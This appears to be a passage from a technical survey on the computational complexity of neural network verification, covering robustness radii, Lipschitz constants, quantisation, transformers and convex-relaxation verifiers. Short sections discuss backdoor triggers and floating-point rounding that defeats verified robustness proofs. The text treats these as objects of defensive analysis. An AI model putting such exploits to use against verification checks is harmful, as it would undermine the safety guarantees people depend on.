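which is positive only if uⱼ exceeds 1 − 1/d. For each element, it takes the largest tⱼ among the sets containing that element, and it outputs the smallest of these values. In the example, the output is ⅓ at (1, 1, 0) and 0 at (½, ½, ½). The radius is the size of the smallest cover times 1 − 1/d, a correction that hardly matters when d is large.

Weng and colleagues define n as the number of neurons, but in the set cover theorem n is the number of elements. The network needs extra neurons for the sets and the maxima, so the constant may be smaller than 0.99 when n is the number of neurons.

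The clique network from the previous section leads to a stronger conclusion. Its output f is at most 5 unless the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour. If there is such a clique, f reaches 6 at a point whose three coordinates add up to at most 2 + 8 + 21 = 31. Now add a fourth input z and define

F(x, z) = f(x) − 5 + max(0, z − 31,000).

The radius around the origin, where F is −5, is at most 31 if the clique exists. If it doesn't, f(x) − 5 is never positive, so a violation requires z > 31,000. Approximating the radius to within a factor below 1,000 would therefore reveal whether the clique exists. Since we can replace 31,000 with a larger number, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any approximation factor unless P = NP, even for networks with one hidden layer. This is an inference from the clique reduction.

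### The largest output

To prove that f never exceeds a threshold on a region P, a verifier needs an upper bound on

M = max { f(x) : x ∈ P }.

Froese and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates M within any constant factor, even for networks with one hidden layer. An estimate a with a ≤ M ≤ Ca, for some positive constant C, is positive exactly when M is, so computing it would solve the positivity problem. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* extends this result to every multiplicative factor and proves that the approximation problem is W[L]-hard in the number of inputs for L hidden layers. So unless FPT = W[1], approximating M does not remove the number of inputs from the exponent.

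Estimating the maximum M is also hard when the guarantee is additive, |a − M| ≤ e, and e is below ½. The maximum of the clique network is at least 1 higher if the clique exists, so such an estimate a would reveal whether it does. This answers a possible objection to the argument above, that it depends on maxima near 0, where a relative error means little. Adding 100 to a network's output changes the ratio between an estimate and the truth, but not the difficulty of finding the maximum.

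Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 also multiplies the gap by 1,000, so an additive error has to be measured relative to the range of the output. With a second hidden layer, a network can compute max(0, f(x) − 5), which always lies between 0 and 1. Its maximum is 1 if the clique exists and 0 otherwise. Always answering ½ gives an error of exactly ½, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller error unless P = NP.

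*Iterated Narrow Networks* reaches a similar conclusion for verification with a tolerance δ that is part of the input. The problem is to distinguish networks with an output within δ of the forbidden region from those whose outputs are all more than 2δ away. This problem is NP-complete at width 6, including for many smooth activation functions.

### An exception for cut networks

The maximum of g_G, the maximum-cut network that adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges of a graph, is easier to approximate. If the graph has m edges, assigning each vertex to one of two groups at random cuts m/2 edges on average. The maximum therefore lies between m/2 and m, so m/2 is within a factor of 2 of it.

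In the 1990s, Goemans and Williamson found a much better method. It first assigns a vector vᵢ of length 1 to each vertex and maximises the sum of

(1 − vᵢ · vⱼ)/2

over all edges. An edge contributes 1 if its two vectors point in opposite directions and 0 if they are equal. Any cut gives such an assignment, with one vector for the first group and its opposite for the second. The best sum S is therefore at least as large as the maximum cut. Finding S is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

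The method then picks a random plane through the origin and groups the vertices by the side on which their vectors lie. If two vectors form an angle θ, the plane separates them with probability θ/π, while their edge contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to S. The ratio of these two numbers is smallest at about 134 degrees, where it is 0.878. The average cut therefore has at least 0.878·S edges, so

0.878·S ≤ M ≤ S.

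For the triangle, the best vectors lie at angles of 120 degrees to each other. Each edge contributes ¾, so S = 2.25. A random plane always separates one vector from the other two, which gives a cut of size 2. So the method proves g ≤ 2.25 and finds an input with g = 2. The upper bound is enough to prove, without splitting into cases, that g stays below 2.5, but not that g ≤ 2.

For a long time, nobody knew whether 0.878 was the best possible ratio. Håstad had shown that beating 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard. Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell then showed that beating the 0.878 ratio is also NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture, which Khot proposed in 2002, is true. A unique game is a list of constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of one variable in a pair determines the only acceptable value of the other. The conjecture states that for every ε > 0, if the variables have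 enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from games in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction ε.

OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026, as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. It is therefore NP-hard to approximate the maximum of a cut network to within a factor better than 0.878. It is also NP-hard to distinguish cut networks whose maximum is at least 0.844m from those whose maximum is at most 0.743m. Deciding whether g_G ≤ 0.8m thus remains hard even if every network satisfies or violates the property by at least 0.04m.

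The ratio of 0.878 applies to cut networks because all their terms are non-negative. If we subtract 1.9 from the output of the triangle network, its maximum falls to 0.1 and the upper bound falls to 0.35, which is 3.5 times the maximum. If we subtract 2 instead, the maximum is 0 and the upper bound is 0.25, so no multiple of the maximum equals the bound.

Negative output weights have a similar effect. In the network that Froese and colleagues used for the positivity problem, some edges have negative weights, so large terms can cancel and leave a tiny maximum. Rounding with a random plane is also a problem for these edges. The plane separates two vectors at an angle of 10 degrees with a probability of 5.6%, but the semidefinite program counts only 0.8% of the weight of the edge between them. This difference helps when the weight is positive, but makes the cut worse than the program predicts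 when it is negative.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant measures how fast the output can change:

Lₚ(f) = sup |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖ₚ over all x ≠ y.

The number p specifies which distance is used. For p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs, for p = 2 the usual Euclidean distance, and for p = ∞ the largest change to any single input. If the output at x is a margin c away from violating the property, the robustness radius is at least c/Lₚ(f), so an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant Lₚ(f) gives a lower bound on the radius.

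Since a ReLU network is affine on each linear region, Lₚ(f) is the largest ℓq norm of its gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the running example, g = 2x₂ − 2x₁ wherever x₁ ≤ x₃ ≤ x₂, so its gradient there is (−2, 2, 0). The gradients in the other regions have the same entries in a different order. For p = ∞, q is 1 and the constant is 4. At (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), where g = 1.4, the output therefore stays below 2 as long as each input changes by less than 0.15.

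Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for p = 2 and one hidden layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* extends this to every positive p, including ∞, and proves W[1]-hardness in the number of inputs. The proof adds to the clique network an input y that shifts all the other inputs together. If the clique exists, then at some point all T terms of the network rise as y increases, with a total slope of 8T². Otherwise, at least one term is flat at every point, and the constant is at most 8T² − 8. With three colours, T is 6 and the two values are 288 and 280.

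This small gap does not rule out an efficient rough estimate, but results for networks with two hidden layers do. In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis proved that approximating the Lipschitz constant of such networks within a factor of N^(1−ε) is NP-hard for p = 1 and p = ∞, where N is the length of the network's description. The later positivity results extend the hardness to every approximation factor. If the clique does not exist, the network max(0, f(x) − 5) is 0 everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive, so an approximation within any factor would distinguish the two cases.

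The Lipschitz constant of an input-convex network is easier to compute for some distances. For p = 1, it is the largest absolute value of any entry of a gradient, and 2d linear programs are enough to find it for d inputs. For p = ∞, finding it takes 2ᵈ linear programs, which is still fixed-parameter tractable. *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the exact problem is W[1]-hard for every rational p strictly between 1 and ∞, even for one hidden layer. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) proves this for Euclidean distance even if each ReLU has at most nine non-zero input weights.

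Approximation helps for these convex networks with one hidden layer when they have few inputs. Shenmaier's random sampling method gets within a fraction ε of the true constant with probability at least 63%, and its running time for d inputs is (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ times a polynomial. With five inputs, the first factor is about 4 million for an error of 10% and 330 billion for an error of 1%, however many ReLUs the network has. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* shows that, unless FPT = W[1], no deterministic algorithm for Euclidean distance can avoid such growth by running in time g(d) times a fixed polynomial in 1/ε and the length of the description. The 2026 papers also derive more precise time bounds, but from the now-refuted ETH.

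Sampling produces a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but a safety proof needs an upper bound. Dividing the result by 1 − ε gives an upper bound that holds only with the stated probability. Ten independent runs raise that probability above 99.99%. In 2026, Cao and colleagues found a deterministic algorithm that eliminates the remaining chance of error. For a fixed number of inputs, the computation it needs is proportional to ε^(−(d−1)/2), up to logarithmic factors.

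### The number of violating inputs

A user might also want to know how common violations are. For a box B, the violating fraction is

v = volume{ x ∈ B : f(x) breaks the property } / volume(B).

If the inputs can take only finitely many values, we count the violating inputs instead. This problem is in #P, the class of problems in which we count the certificates for an instance of an NP problem. Marzari and colleagues proved in 2023 that it is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula.

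The volume is hard to compute for the same reason. Let the function

2·max(0, x − ¼) − 2·max(0, x − ¾)

convert each input to a truth value. It is 0 up to ¼ and 1 from ¾ onwards. The network then evaluates a formula on these values, and a violation requires the formula to be true and every input to lie outside the interval between ¼ and ¾. Each satisfying assignment of n variables then contributes a small box of volume 4⁻ⁿ. The clause (a or b or not c) has seven satisfying assignments, so v = 7/64. In general, multiplying v by 4ⁿ gives the number of satisfying assignments.

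Approximating the number of violations within any factor is NP-hard, because the estimate would show whether that number is 0. However, Stockmeyer proved in the 1980s that a randomised algorithm can approximate a count in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems. For neural networks, Marzari and colleagues proposed a randomised method that bounds the number of violations with a provable level of confidence.

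Additive estimates of v are easy to get. About 38,000 random inputs are enough to estimate v to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, regardless of the network's size or how many inputs it takes. But such an estimate is little help in detecting rare violations. The network g + s from the first section, with its narrow spike, violates the property g + s ≤ 2 on only about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of the box. A million random inputs would all miss that region about 95% of the time.

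Counting a network's linear regions is a separate problem, but Stargalla and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that it is also #P-hard with one hidden layer.

### Bounds without a guaranteed accuracy

Despite these results, a verifier can quickly compute an upper bound U on M. If U is below the threshold, the network is safe. Hardness of approximation means only that a fast verifier cannot guarantee that U is close to M on every network.

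Weng and colleagues proposed two such methods alongside their hardness proof. The table shows results for one of them, Fast-Lin, on classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR). Each number is the largest change to any pixel, averaged over 100 images. The certified value is a lower bound on the radius, while an attack gives an upper bound by finding a violation.

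| Network | Certified | Exact | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.031 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 neurons | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0082 | unknown | 0.130 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0013 | unknown | 0.022 |

On the two small networks, Fast-Lin certified a radius 2.5 to 3 times smaller than the exact one, but ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, the verifier that computed the exact radius. Reluplex could not handle the larger networks. Fast-Lin took about 2 seconds per image on the larger MNIST network and 11 seconds on the CIFAR network, but its bounds were about 16 times smaller than the perturbations found by attacks, and the true radius could lie anywhere between the two.

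## Do other activations, arithmetic or architectures change the answer?

The results so far concern ReLU networks that run once, in exact arithmetic, on a fixed number of inputs. Deployed systems often use smooth activation functions, round every number, apply the same layers repeatedly or read text of varying length. None of these changes makes the general problem easy, and some make it harder or even undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly.

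### Smooth activation functions

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = eᶻ/(eᶻ + 1), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Tanh has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1, and GELU, which is common in language models, resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. Fixing the activation pattern of a ReLU network leaves an affine map, but a sigmoid network has no linear pieces. Each sigmoid neuron adds an equation such as y(eᶻ + 1) = eᶻ to the verification problem.

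Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and inequalities. Mathematicians have been trying since the 1950s to determine whether such an algorithm exists once the exponential function is added. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proved that this open problem is equivalent to whether verification is decidable for networks that combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, the function ln(max(0, z) + 1).

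One direction is easy, because exponentials can describe all four activations. For the other, they rebuilt the logarithm from the activations. For x between 0 and 1,

ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1).

At x = ½ the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, which add up to −0.6931, or ln ½. A query can express the inverse functions by requiring a number a with σ(a) = x. Because ln a + ln b = ln(ab), queries with logarithms can also express multiplication.

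This second direction needs NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh, exact verification might be decidable even if Tarski's problem has a negative answer. *Verisig* (2018) shows that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory about exponentials, is true.

Allowing a tolerance δ, as in the previous section, removes the uncertainty. A checker can compute the network's output on a proposed input to within δ/4 and accept if the result lies within 1.5δ of the forbidden region. It accepts whenever the true distance is at most δ, because the computed distance is then at most 1.25δ, and rejects whenever the true distance is more than 2δ, because the computed distance is then more than 1.75δ. If the closest output lies between δ and 2δ, either answer is acceptable.

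The problem is still NP-hard for smooth networks because they can approximate ReLU networks. For example, ln(1 + e^(1000z))/1000 differs from max(0, z) by at most 0.0007. *Iterated Narrow Networks* gives a general method for approximating ReLU networks with sigmoid, tanh, GELU and many other functions, using two extra neurons per layer. With a tolerance, the problem is therefore NP-complete for smooth networks, as it is for ReLU networks.

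### Quantised networks

Engineers often quantise a network, which means storing its numbers with only a few bits, to save memory and energy. For example, an 8-bit fixed-point format with four bits after the binary point covers −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 1/16.

A quantised network has finitely many inputs, so a verifier could in principle test them all, but an image with 784 pixels of 8 bits each has 2⁶²⁷² possible values. The violation problem remains NP-hard, because the reduction from 3-SAT needs only simple weights such as 0, 1 and ½. Membership in NP is easier to prove than it is with real numbers, since a violating input has a fixed number of bits and is therefore a short certificate.

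Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that verifying quantised networks can be PSPACE-hard. Their conditions can refer to individual bits of the output, which linear inequalities cannot do. They also write the width of the number format in binary, so a width of 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits to write down, although every number in that format has a million bits.

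The proof uses these long numbers to store truth tables. For example, the statement "for every a there is a b such that exactly one of them is true" needs two-bit numbers, with one bit for each value of a. The network always outputs 01 for a, and its input supplies the two bits for b. The condition requires exactly one of a and b to be 1 in each position, so the input 10 meets it. With k "for every" variables, the numbers have 2ᵏ bits, and a single input can list a response to every case. Deciding whether such statements are true is PSPACE-complete in general.

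Henzinger and colleagues concluded that quantisation makes verification harder. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, dispute this and attribute the added hardness to the bit-level conditions. They distinguish networks whose weights are already stored in the quantised number format from networks with rational weights and a separately specified format whose width is written in binary.

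| Arithmetic | Linear conditions | Bit-level conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational numbers | NP-complete | not considered |
| Weights already in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Separate fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate floating-point format, constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate floating-point format, any exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

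NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which the certificate may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time.

According to the table, the problem falls outside NP only when it combines bit-level conditions with a separate format. The NP-completeness proof for linear conditions with a separate format assumes that rounding the network to that format takes polynomial time. That assumption is safe for 8 or 64 bits but questionable for 2ᵏ bits, where even writing out the weight 1/3 takes more than polynomial time. Deployed quantised networks use short formats, so NP-completeness is the relevant result for them.

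The PSPACE algorithm reads all numbers one bit at a time from the right, as in schoolbook addition, and stores only the carries, the activation pattern and its current position. Floating-point numbers with different exponents must be shifted before they are added. If the exponents can be large, the algorithm would have to store too many bits to stay within polynomial space.

Quantised networks were harder for the solvers of the time, and worst-case complexity classes do not show how much harder. Henzinger and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that used 6-bit numbers. At the largest perturbation they tried, an existing method solved 1 of 97 problems, while their improved encoding solved 54.

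### When the program rounds differently from the proof

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, while most verifiers prove statements about real numbers. A double-precision number has 53 significant bits, so it cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 exactly, and the computer rounds this sum to 2⁵³. Therefore

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

The result depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, so the order of the additions can change from one run to the next.

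Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can invalidate a proof in practice. They found images for which a complete verifier had certified robustness, but a permitted change still altered the label the actual program returned. The proofs had succeeded by margins smaller than the program's rounding errors.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on the numerical precision or the order of additions. Each of the eight verifiers they tested failed to detect this dependence at least once. Most of the verifiers accounted for their own rounding errors, but only to correctly bound the network's output in real arithmetic. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the deployed program would still round.

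If the deployed program always uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules, a verifier can use them too and compute bounds that hold for the program. If the order can vary, the bounds have to hold for every possible order. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the order that gives the largest or smallest result is NP-hard.

A verifier does not need to find the worst order of summation if the property holds by a large enough margin. In single precision, the rounding error of a sum of n products is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. For 784 products whose absolute values add up to 100, this is about 0.005. The verifier can allow for this error at every neuron and carry it through the later layers. This method is safe but may reject correct networks. For the sum with 2⁵³ above, the double-precision allowance is about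 6, which is larger than the correct answer, so the verifier could not certify a network that relied on that sum.

In quantised networks that use integers, the order of addition does not affect the result as long as no intermediate sum exceeds the format's range.

### Applying the same network repeatedly

Some systems feed a network's output back into it. An aircraft controller, for example, observes the situation, acts, and observes the new situation. The violation problem is then to decide whether some starting point in a given region leads to a forbidden state within T steps.

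For ReLU networks of width 4, *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that the complexity depends on how the time limit T is given:

- If T is written in unary, as a row of T marks, the problem is NP-complete.
- If T is written in binary, it is NEXP-complete.
- If there is no time limit, it is undecidable.

If the limit T is written in unary, the T copies of the network form an ordinary feedforward network whose size is polynomial in the length of the description. In binary, a limit of one million takes only 20 digits, so the copies can be exponentially larger than the description. The NEXP result also rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without assuming P ≠ NP, because the time hierarchy theorem implies that no NEXP-complete problem has one.

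The proof uses the Turing machine simulation mentioned earlier. The machine's tape holds 0s and 1s, and its head reads one symbol at a time. One number stores the symbols to the left of the head, starting with the nearest. A second number stores the rest, starting with the symbol under the head. Both numbers use base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1.

Suppose that the symbols to the left are 1, 0 and those from the head onwards are 0, 1, 1. The two numbers are

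3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16 and 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 31/64.

The machine now reads the 0, replaces it with a 1 and moves right. The network divides the left number by 4 and puts the digit 3 in front, which gives 3/4 + 13/64 = 61/64. It multiplies the right number by 4 and removes the leading digit, which gives 124/64 − 1 = 15/16. These are the codes for 1, 1, 0 and 1, 1, as required. This example leaves out the machine's internal state, which is also stored in the leading digits of the right number. The third of the four numbers provides working space, and the fourth records invalid digits.

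A single network can therefore run any program for as long as necessary. An algorithm that could decide whether the network ever reaches a forbidden state could also decide whether any given program eventually stops, which Turing proved impossible. Even estimating the lowest output over all steps to within less than ¼ is also NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable for the same three kinds of time limit.

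The construction needs unlimited precision. Every move multiplies one of the numbers, and any error in it, by 4. After 27 moves in one direction, a double-precision number has no correct bits left. On a real computer, four 64-bit numbers have only 2²⁵⁶ possible states, so the sequence must eventually repeat and the problem is decidable, though not necessarily practical to solve. The researchers believe but have not proved that networks that never increase the distance between two points avoid the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases.

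Bollig includes a similar result for recurrent networks, which read a new input at every step. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary network of this kind accepts at least one input sequence.

### Transformers and graph networks

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, turn a text into a list of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. For each position in the list, an attention layer scores the other positions and uses the scores to combine their vectors. Softmax attention takes an average weighted toward vectors with higher scores, while hardmax attention averages only the vectors with the highest score.

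In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether a given transformer encoder accepts at least one input text. An encoder reads the whole text and produces one output. The question is a violation problem if acceptance means that something has gone wrong.

The answer depends on the type of attention, the precision and the input length. In the table, n is the input length or the upper limit on that length.

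| Attention | Precision | Input length | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax | exact | any | undecidable |
| Hardmax | proportional to log n bits | any | undecidable |
| Hardmax | exact | at most n, in unary | NP-complete |
| Hardmax | exact | at most n, in binary | NEXP-complete |
| Softmax or hardmax, repeating position codes | fixed number of bits | any | in NEXP |
| Softmax or hardmax, arbitrary position codes | fixed number of bits | any | decidable, NEXP-hard |
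| Unique hard attention with masking | fixed number of bits | any | EXPSPACE-complete |

The undecidability proof uses tiling problems, which specify which square tiles may stand side by side and which may stand one below another. Each row can represent a Turing machine's tape at one moment, so finding a complete tiling amounts to finding a run that halts. The input text lists the tiles row by row. Counting from row 0, row i has i + 1 tiles, so the tile directly below any tile in row i comes i + 1 positions later in the text. Attention heads can compute that position and check that the two tiles match. The position numbers grow only polynomially with the length of the text, so a logarithmic number of bits is enough to store them.

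A transformer that computes with a fixed number of bits can retain only limited information about a very long text. If its position codes repeat, one can cut certain passages without changing the output. The shortest accepted text is therefore at most exponentially long, so deciding whether the transformer accepts any text is in NEXP, with that text as the certificate. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether their hardness results hold for softmax.

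The last row of the table comes from *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025). In unique hard attention, each position copies the vector of the one other position with the highest score, and ties go to the leftmost or rightmost. Masking restricts the search to earlier or later positions. With both, a position can find its nearest match in one direction, which helps a small transformer check very long patterns.

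A text can consist of numbered blocks, 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on, each with a symbol attached. A transformer can check that each number is one more than the last and that neighbouring symbols fit together. Bergsträßer and colleagues use such blocks to simulate a Turing machine with an exponentially long tape. As a result, some transformers of size roughly proportional to N accept only texts of doubly exponential length, about 2^(2^N). For N = 10, this number has 309 digits.

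Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is equally hard. As with NEXP, this rules out polynomial-time algorithms, and the conclusion needs no unproved assumption. But the proof depends on unlimited text length, so it doesn't cover a model with a fixed context window, which belongs to the bounded case.

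The same contrast between bounded and unbounded inputs arises for graph networks, which take a graph as input and update each vertex using information from its neighbours. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is undecidable for specific graph networks.

### One change that works on every input

Checking robustness means determining whether some change to one input causes an error. An attacker may instead want a backdoor trigger, a single pattern that causes a chosen error on every input to which it is added. Deciding whether a trigger exists therefore combines two quantifiers, "there exists a pattern" and "for all inputs".

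*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that detecting such triggers is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks if the trigger's values come from a finite list. The same class appeared in the problem of training a robust network, where a proposed answer is also hard to check. Unless the hierarchy of classes above NP collapses, no method can detect these triggers with a polynomial number of robustness checks.

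Membership in Σ₂ᵖ follows from Sontag's 1985 theorem about formulas with linear constraints. Each ReLU contributes a few such constraints, so the network becomes a formula proportional to its own size. The number of alternations between "there exists" and "for all" in that formula determines the level of the polynomial hierarchy.

The hardness proof uses a network that counts the satisfied clauses of a formula. The trigger sets some of the variables, and it succeeds if no choice of the others satisfies every clause. For example, take (a or b) and (not a or not b), where the trigger sets a. Neither a = 1 (true) nor a = 0 (false) works as a trigger, because giving b the opposite value satisfies both clauses. But when a = ½, the network treats both a and "not a" as false. Satisfying both clauses would then require b and "not b" to be true at the same time, so the count never exceeds 1 and the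 trigger succeeds. Restricting the trigger to a finite list of values, here 0 and 1, rules out ½.

The problem of finding a universal perturbation, a single small change added to every image, has the same logical form. If the perturbation has to work on a whole region of images, Sontag's theorem places the problem in Σ₂ᵖ, but Wurm gives only an initial classification. The problem stays in NP if the perturbation has to work only on a finite list of images, since a checker can test it on each one.

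Properties that involve several inputs are not always harder to verify. Counterfactual fairness, for example, compares the decisions for two versions of a person who differ only in a protected characteristic. It contains only "for all" statements, and Wurm proves that verifying it is coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

The complexity changes more sharply when the weights are uncertain, for instance because of memory faults or imprecise analogue hardware. Suppose each weight can lie anywhere in a small interval, and we ask whether some choice of weights causes a violation. The constraints can then include products of unknown weights from successive layers, so they are no longer linear. Wurm proves that this problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which was the first section's example of a problem probably outside NP. It remains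 this hard for networks without ReLUs, whose violation problem is a linear program when the weights are fixed.

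## How do fast verifiers work, and what is the convex relaxation barrier?

A verifier that may return "unknown" does not have to solve a hard problem. Fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They replace the network with a convex set that contains every output the network can produce on the input region, and then find the largest output in that set. If this output meets the property, so does the network on the whole region. Otherwise, either the network violates the property or the set is too large, and the verifier returns "unknown" because it can't determine which.

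Most fast verifiers build the convex set from separate pieces, one for each ReLU. This makes them quick, but it limits their precision, and extra computing time can't remove that limit. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) named and measured this limit.

### Intervals and triangles

The verifier works through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, it first needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the incoming value z. The cheapest way to get them is interval arithmetic. Suppose that

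z = 2h₁ − 3h₂ + 1,

where h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1. The upper limit combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, because h₂ has a negative weight, which gives u = 3. The lower limit does the opposite and gives l = −2. The output of the ReLU then lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), here 0 and 3, and the next layer starts from these limits.

If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always active and its output y equals z. If u is at most 0, y is always 0. In both cases the verifier can use the exact equation. The remaining ReLUs, with l below 0 and u above 0, are undecided (many papers call them unstable). The graph of an undecided ReLU is a bent line, and the smallest convex set that contains it is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u):

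y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For l = −2 and u = 3, the upper side is y ≤ 3(z + 2)/5. At z = 0 it allows y to be as large as 1.2, although the true output is 0. The error is always largest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l), so narrower limits make the relaxation more accurate. With limits of −0.1 and 0.1, the error is at most 0.05.

Ehlers (2017) proposed this triangle relaxation in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. All its conditions are linear, so together with the affine layers they form a linear program. Ehlers obtained the first limits from interval arithmetic, then minimised and maximised each neuron's value with linear programs and used the results to draw smaller triangles. He could repeat this process. Reluplex used a looser region, as Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network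 Verification*. The flat limit y ≤ u replaced the triangle's sloping side.

### Bounding the output with lines

Solving a linear program for every neuron is slow on a large network. Linear bound propagation avoids this by bounding each undecided ReLU with only two lines. The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and the lower line is y = λz, where λ can be any number from 0 to 1.

To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier starts at the last layer and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. This gives an affine function of the previous layer's values. The verifier repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. It can then maximise the function over a box without a solver, by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and its lower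 limit otherwise.

For example, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ lie between 0 and 1, and take

q = max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₃).

Both ReLUs receive values between −1 and 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2 and

q ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − λ(x₁ − x₃).

With λ = 0, the right-hand side is at most 1, which is the true maximum of q. With λ = 1, it reaches 1.5 at (0, 0, 1). Both bounds are valid, but the choice of slope makes the second looser.

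Several well-known verifiers differ mainly in how they choose this slope. Fast-Lin, whose results appeared in the section on approximation, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which chooses a slope for each ReLU separately, usually 0 or 1, to keep the area between the two lines small. CROWN certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's and could handle a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. It also works for sigmoid and tanh, using lines above and below their curves.

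DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019), uses the same mathematics as CROWN and also accounts for floating-point rounding in the verifier. Later verifiers adjust the slopes to fit the property. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues do this by gradient ascent, a method also used to train networks, in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022). Every λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. According to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), the best verifiers still rely on such lines.

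### The running example in three ways

The table shows how to derive the bounds 6 and 3 given in earlier sections for the running example, g = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|. Each ReLU receives a value z between −1 and 1.

| Method | Upper bound on one ReLU | Upper bound on one absolute value | Upper bound on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Triangle relaxation | (z + 1)/2 | 1 | 3 |
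| Exact | max(0, z) | 1 | 2 |

CROWN also gives 3. All six output weights are positive, so it uses only the upper lines, which are the upper sides of the triangles.

Intervals allow both ReLUs in an absolute value to be 1 at once. The triangles rule this out, since their upper bounds for z and −z always add up to 1.

The remaining excess, from 2 to 3, comes from treating the three absolute values separately. At the point (½, ½, ½), every ReLU receives 0 and outputs 0, but its triangle also allows ½, the average of its true outputs of 0 at z = −1 and 1 at z = 1. Any one of the six ReLUs could reach ½ by this averaging, but all six could do so together only if some inputs made all three differences 1 or −1. No such inputs exist, because three numbers between 0 and 1 can't all be a distance of 1 apart. The relaxation constrains each ReLU only by its own triangle, so it doesn't rule out this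 combination.

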